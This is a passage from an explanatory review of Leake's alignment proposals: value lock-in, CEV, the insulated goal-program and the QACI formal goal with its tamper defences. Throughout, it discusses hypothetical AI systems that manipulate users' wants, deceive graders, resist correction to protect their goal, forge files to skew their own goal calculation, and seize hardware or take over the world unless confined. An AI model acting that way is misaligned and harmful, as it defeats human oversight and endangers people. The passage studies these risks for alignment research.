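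Another commenter defended lock-in with a thought experiment. Humanity alternates forever between 1,000 years of valuing freedom and well-being and 1,000 years of valuing slavery and the joy of hurting people, unless an AI enforces one set of values. Should the AI enforce the first set, the second, a compromise, or the cycle? The example makes it hard to say casually that later values deserve equal respect, but someone asked during the cruel millennium would choose cruelty just as confidently. If you did not know which phase the AI would arrive in, enforcing the values of the moment would give an even chance of permanent freedom or permanent cruelty, while leaving the cycle alone would give equal time to each. The average is the same, so the choice depends on how much you fear the worst case.

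The thought experiment therefore shows that people prefer their own values to terrible ones. It supports lock-in only for someone who is sure of living in the good phase, which people who fear lock-in are not. It also supports a narrow rule better than Leake's broad one, because a permanent ban on slavery would remove much of the horror and leave most other questions open.

The last comment pointed out that hardly anyone alive 100 years ago is alive today. Values can change greatly over a century without any individual changing much, because the old die and the young replace them. So the past century is weak evidence that people who locked in their values would come to regret it. But if this replacement caused much of past moral change, a future without it may correct fewer mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues note that medicine could eliminate aging, and that AIs need not die at all. They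 cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Who is "us"?

Leake sometimes writes of "my" values and sometimes of the values of "us now". CEV starts with every living human, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. According to Arbital, nobody needs to add the dead or other mammals explicitly, because the living would, on reflection, give them a say if they ought to have one. But the AI's builders could use the same reasoning to extrapolate only themselves, trusting their own reflective selves to be generous. Arbital acknowledges this and gives political reasons for including all living people, who can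 protest if they are left out. "Everyone alive" is also a simple rule to agree on.

A commenter on Arbital replied that equal shares are only one of many possible lines. A rich person might want weight to depend on present influence, and a parent of many children might want future generations to have weight. Equal shares would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so they seem a poor way to avoid a fight over AI.

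Under CEV, future people depend on the goodwill of the living. Leake has remarked that if her only terminal value were to go on a rollercoaster, an AI aligned with her would want her to ride one, not to ride one itself. In the same way, an AI aligned with selfish people would serve only those people. Leake expects present values to be cosmopolitan enough to prevent this. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* is less confident, and cites a rough estimate that 10% of people lack empathy, though probably to varying degrees.

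Arbital considers a much worse case, in which 90% of people would, even on reflection, allow artificial people to be created in order to hurt them. It suggests giving a veto to the extrapolated values of the project's contributors. After a first veto, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of anyone's mind that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. After a second, it would shut down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would give the contributors a power that nobody else has.

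Leaving out future people closes the loophole that worried Leake, because nobody can create more people whose values count once the deadline has passed. Before then, though, anyone who knew about the deadline would have a strong reason to influence what living people want. Idealization could undo the effects of lies, but perhaps not those of a childhood designed to produce an adult with particular values. A child born the day after the deadline would have no share, however long the arrangement lasted.

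## Can a formal goal be put beyond tampering?

Leake's post offers past-user satisfaction as one technical idea for carrying out its remedy. An AI told to keep its user satisfied can succeed by changing what the user will want, but it cannot change what the user wanted last Tuesday. Even if it forged the user's diary and every other record of that day, misleading anyone who read them, the user would still have wanted the same things that day.

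The post does not explain how an AI would learn what a past person wanted, or what that person would have said about situations they never imagined. Leake's explanation of QACI supplies part of the connection to formal goals. In it, she traces the idea of serving a fixed, past version of the user to PreDCA, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an AI that carries out the values of its human predecessor. She also defends locking in meta-values and says that an AI cannot hijack the true result of a calculation that takes no input. The claim that QACI cures generalized wireheading is an inference from these writings, and Leake does not state it in them.

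### A program the AI has no reason to change

Leake's simplest formal goal is the insulated goal-program. Designers write a program that would produce something valuable if it ran, then build an AI whose only goal is to run that program unaltered. For example, the program could simulate a town of researchers who have as long as they like to work out what a good future would be and then create it inside the simulation. The AI would gain nothing by deceiving the researchers, as it might if its goal were to win their approval, because a run with deceived researchers would be a run of a different program. The designers therefore don't have to make the program withstand a powerful optimizer working against it.

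The AI would do whatever it takes to run the program, including turning the Earth and everything else it can reach into computers. Leake accepts this, giving up the physical world in the hope that people, or at least their values, survive inside the program. Ideally, she says, the program would receive the state of the world from before the AI changed it, and might then simulate the Earth again. This fits awkwardly with her defense of people who care about what actually happens, since the parent who would refuse the reassuring pill might also refuse to exchange their child for a simulated one.

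One commenter objected that nobody knows how to write such a program. The obvious ingredient is a human mind copied into a computer, and that will probably arrive after the AI it is meant to guide. Another commenter pointed out that the inhabitants of a simulated utopia could build a misaligned AI, which would destroy the utopia.

### Asking a question in the past

QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, uses a fixed calculation to find out what a person would want. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a very large file of random data and a researcher immediately opens it. The real file contains only noise, so the researcher does nothing more. The calculation is then about what would have happened if the file had contained a readable question. In that case, the researcher would have worked on the question for about a week and saved an answer, and that answer defines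 the AI's goal. The AI never asks anyone the question, so it has to estimate what the answer would have been.

Leake worked out the mathematics with Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, build up a long series of definitions, which reduce to roughly this:

Score(a) = Σₕ w(h) × Σᵣ pₕ(r | q′) × uᵣ(a)

- **a** is an action the AI could take, written as a string of bits, such as a command for a computer to execute.
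- **h** is a hypothesis about how the universe began, how it develops, where in it the researcher's file is, and how to replace the file's contents.
- **w(h)** is the weight of that hypothesis. Hypotheses get more weight if they are simple and find the file with short, fast programs.
- **q′** is the question that replaces the random data.
- **r** is a possible answer.
- **pₕ(r | q′)** is the share of weight that r gets among the answers found after the replacement, if h is true. Only answers that work as scoring formulas count, and their shares add up to 1.
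- **uᵣ(a)** is the score, from 0 to 1, that the formula in answer r gives to action a.
- **Σₕ** and **Σᵣ** mean adding up over all hypotheses and all answers.

This version averages the answers' scores, which is one of two ways of combining them that Leake and Persson consider.

Their example of a first question is "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of the original file. Suppose 80% of the weight goes to hypotheses that locate the right file. In these, the researcher spends the week writing a formula that gives 0.9 to plan A, which starts a carefully designed second AI, and 0.2 to plan B, which starts a hastily designed one. The other 20% goes to hypotheses that locate unrelated data instead, and the garbled result gives A 0.3 and B 0.8. Plan A's overall score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and plan B's is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An AI that estimated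 these numbers well would choose A.

The researcher doesn't have to finish in a week. The answer can be a formula that runs QACI again on a new question, with notes for the researcher who opens it. A chain of 500 such weeks would amount to almost ten years of work, although each week would begin with the same researcher, who would know about the other weeks only from the notes. Leake considers this a way of implementing CEV. She expects a reasonable person to ask for a world where people can reflect on their values and choose which to endorse, not one where everyone is made to watch the most popular television show of 2023.

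A commenter on the wider plan objected that their own morality relies on fuzzy pattern recognition that no simple formula could capture. QACI does not need such a formula, because it refers to a person who already has that ability. Leake wants the reference to be mathematical because an AI's concepts may change as it learns. A string of bits is easier to define exactly than a person, and an AI told to protect "people" might change its idea of a person as its understanding of physics and minds improved.

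### Why overwriting the formula gains nothing

According to Africa and Ting, preventing wireheading requires systems that do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. With a formal goal, however, an AI could have full access to its own memory and still have nothing to gain by changing it.

Suppose an AI's reward is whatever number is stored in a certain place in its memory, currently 0.32. If the AI writes 1 there, its reward becomes 1. A second AI has the goal of taking the action with the highest Score, and keeps a copy of the Score formula in memory. It can replace that copy with a formula that gives every action a 1, but an action whose Score was 0.32 still has a Score of 0.32, just as 7 × 8 is still 56 after someone paints "57" on a calculator's display.

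Replacing the copy could even lead the AI to choose B. Like Everitt and Hutter's agent that foresees changes to its own reward function, the AI would therefore protect the copy and resist correction.

This protection works only if the AI wants the value of the formula, not the number its hardware reports. An AI that wants the reported number to be high can write a higher one, so it is in the same position as the first AI.

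### Finding the right file

QACI's formula depends on picking out one file from everything in the universe. It doesn't rely on a camera that could be covered, but forged files could interfere with the selection. The histories that the formula adds up include what the AI does after its launch. If the AI would fill the universe with fake question-and-answer files, some hypotheses with weight in the sum will pick out the fakes. The AI's dispositions therefore help determine the sum, even though the AI cannot change it.

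Leake recognized this danger in *QACI the problem of blob location*, where a "blob" is a string of data. She distinguishes naive mistakes, in which the calculation finds the wrong data and gets garbled results, from adversarial ones, in which an AI or even distant aliens plant data for it to find. She hopes that naive mistakes will mostly cancel out. Adversarial ones are worse because they all shift the result in the same direction. If every wrong hypothesis in the example above gave plan A 0 and plan B 1, B would win once those hypotheses had more than about 41% of the weight.

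Leake and Persson's formula has several defenses against tampering. It locates a file using pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with different contents in the file. A pair counts only if it works for every possible file of that length. It gets less weight if the programs are complicated or slow, or if the altered world shares little of its past with the real one.

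The formula also uses two large "observation" files to fix the question's place in time. Leake and Persson suggest filling them with the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and a full explanation of QACI. People would produce one before the question file and the other after it but before launch. When a pair of programs matches several moments, the formula uses only the moment with the most weight, and weight falls roughly with the square of the time elapsed. A million later forgeries therefore could not outweigh a genuine answer that the same pair had found. This rule would not exclude a pair that matched only the forgeries, though that pair would have less weight because the forgeries came later.

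Each answer also carries a signature of 2³¹ bits, about two billion, computed from the answer and the question. Without a signature, the calculation would find whatever answers were easiest to find, and a short text such as "yes" exists in countless places. The signature also has to be something people can compute but the AI can't. Leake and Persson suggest one that takes a quantum computer to produce, with the AI confined to ordinary computers. That might restrain the first AI, but a successor with control of the world's factories could presumably build a quantum computer.

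None of these defenses comes with a proof that the right file gets most of the weight. Leake thought people could test the method of finding files to some extent, but Leake and Persson report no test. Leake hopes the researcher in the counterfactual will devise a good decision theory to deal with hostile agents elsewhere in the sum. Leake and Persson's alternative to averaging is a bargaining method called Rose, which is meant to weaken threats.

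### The person who answers

The AI might try to manipulate the researcher through the wording of a question. QACI prevents this by fixing the first question in advance and leaving the researcher to write any others. The researcher could still mislead later versions of themselves by accident, or be hit by a truck during the week. Leake proposes running many weeks in parallel and having the researcher check the results in later weeks. If each week had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance that three weeks all failed would be 1 in 8,000. But the same person would be working in each, so a prejudice or a mistaken theory would probably appear in all three.

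The researcher would also know that they were in a hypothetical world, since the file was supposed to contain noise, and that their answer might decide the future of the real one. Leake thinks some people understand such situations well enough to act sensibly in them.

*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024), a post by another supporter of QACI, led to a dispute over whose answers to trust. A commenter asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had bad values or had good values and bad judgment. The post's author was 60% confident that both men and almost everyone else would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. The author conceded that choosing the person would be a huge problem if this was wrong, but said the likely candidates were alignment researchers, who tended to be altruistic. The commenter replied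 that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before his fraud came to light.

The commenter did not want an AI to maximize anyone's extrapolated values, even the commenter's own, because a person living in a normal society may value different things from the same person "given-keys-to-the-universe". This is a serious difficulty for QACI, which puts its researcher in that position. The commenter preferred to refer the AI to a social process that most people could justifiably trust. QACI could use a group instead of one researcher, but its designers would still have to choose the group and its rules. Fixing the judge in the past stops the AI from corrupting the judge later, but it doesn't ensure that the designers chose a good judge.

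### Acting before the answer is known

Nobody can calculate the formula, since it adds up histories of every universe that a computer could simulate. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that this doesn't matter, because a highly intelligent AI will understand human values and many other things anyway, and the formula only has to specify which of them to pursue. Leake similarly argues that people can guess fairly well what a friend is thinking about now, even though working it out from the beginning of the universe would take an impossible amount of computation.

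A guess can be wrong, though, and the AI cannot check it against the true answer. The same commenter asked what would stop an AI from making a catastrophic mistake while it was too limited to understand its goal fully but confident enough to act. The author suggested adapting Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle", but had no worked-out version for QACI. Leake herself describes a formal goal as "eventually aligned", meaning it leads to good results if the AI pursuing it is capable enough. Designers would then have to make sure their AI was capable enough before they launched it.

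Another critic wanted a plan that could start with a weak AI and gradually make it more capable, so that success did not depend on superintelligence. An Orthogonal researcher replied that QACI now scores actions instead of whole worlds. A weaker AI could therefore produce something modest, such as written advice on reducing the danger from AI. People would then have a chance to notice a bad answer, although advice from a misdirected AI could still be harmful.

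In Leake's design, the first AI produces one action and then stops, so it never learns how the action turned out. When a critic argued that controlling an AI always requires a feedback loop, Leake replied that this AI has none. It would use its one action to launch a second AI that is robust enough to keep its goal intact and correct errors in its copies. If an aligned AI saw that every course led to disaster, it would shut itself down along with all other AIs. Her reply assumes that the first AI is aligned and capable enough to foresee the dangers, and that designers can build such an AI before an AI does irreversible damage.

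The first AI is dangerous even if the formula is perfect. A perfect formula gives it less reason to tamper with the goal, but it still has reason to seize hardware, because more computing power would help it search for a high-scoring action. Leake acknowledges that it would take over the world and kill everyone to get that power if it could. Her design therefore depends on confining the AI so strictly that it can affect the world only through its one output.

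### Getting an AI to pursue a formula

Leake, writing as carado, divides the work into building a formal goal and designing an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it is given. Almost all her public work is on the first part. She considers the second more dangerous, because anyone who knew how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal could choose a terrible one. She has asked people with ideas about the second part to contact her privately.

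Developers cannot train a model to maximize Score directly, because nobody can compute it. They would have to reward the model according to some grader's estimate, which would bring back a judge that the model could deceive or alter. Even with an honest grader, a model trained to get high scores may come to care about something else that accompanied those scores during training, as Turner argued about reward.

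*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* criticizes plans of this kind, though it doesn't mention QACI. It argues that designers do not need an objective that is safe for a capable agent to optimize directly, and that finding one looks harder than the whole alignment problem. Leake thinks the alternative is worse, because continuing with current methods will eventually produce an agent with a coherent goal that nobody chose. She concludes that designers need to build a new kind of AI whose goal they can choose from the start.

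A commenter on the insulated goal-program said that nobody knew how to build an AI motivated to run one, or even what kind of mathematical object a goal is. Another replied that Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism already gives a rough answer, because its goals directly specify which programs should run. This reply answers the second complaint better than the first, since a mathematical description of such an agent is still far from a working agent.

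### Where the work stands

Orthogonal said at its launch that it expected significant progress within months to years. A limited search found no reports from 2025 or 2026 on QACI or the organization's progress. This is weak evidence that the work has stopped, because Orthogonal also said it would be cautious about publishing and considered unlisted posts a reasonable default.

Kosoy's related research has continued. ALTER (2025), an Israeli organization that had supported it, reported that her team had become a separate organization with new funding. One of the team's researchers, known online as Diffractor, presented a paper that year at COLT, a conference on the theory of machine learning. Diffractor also devised the Rose bargaining method that Leake and Persson considered for QACI.

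Most work on aligning AI instead adjusts trained models by optimizing their outputs. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff do this, at most of the large AI companies. Those models have no formula for a goal that anyone could inspect or protect from tampering.
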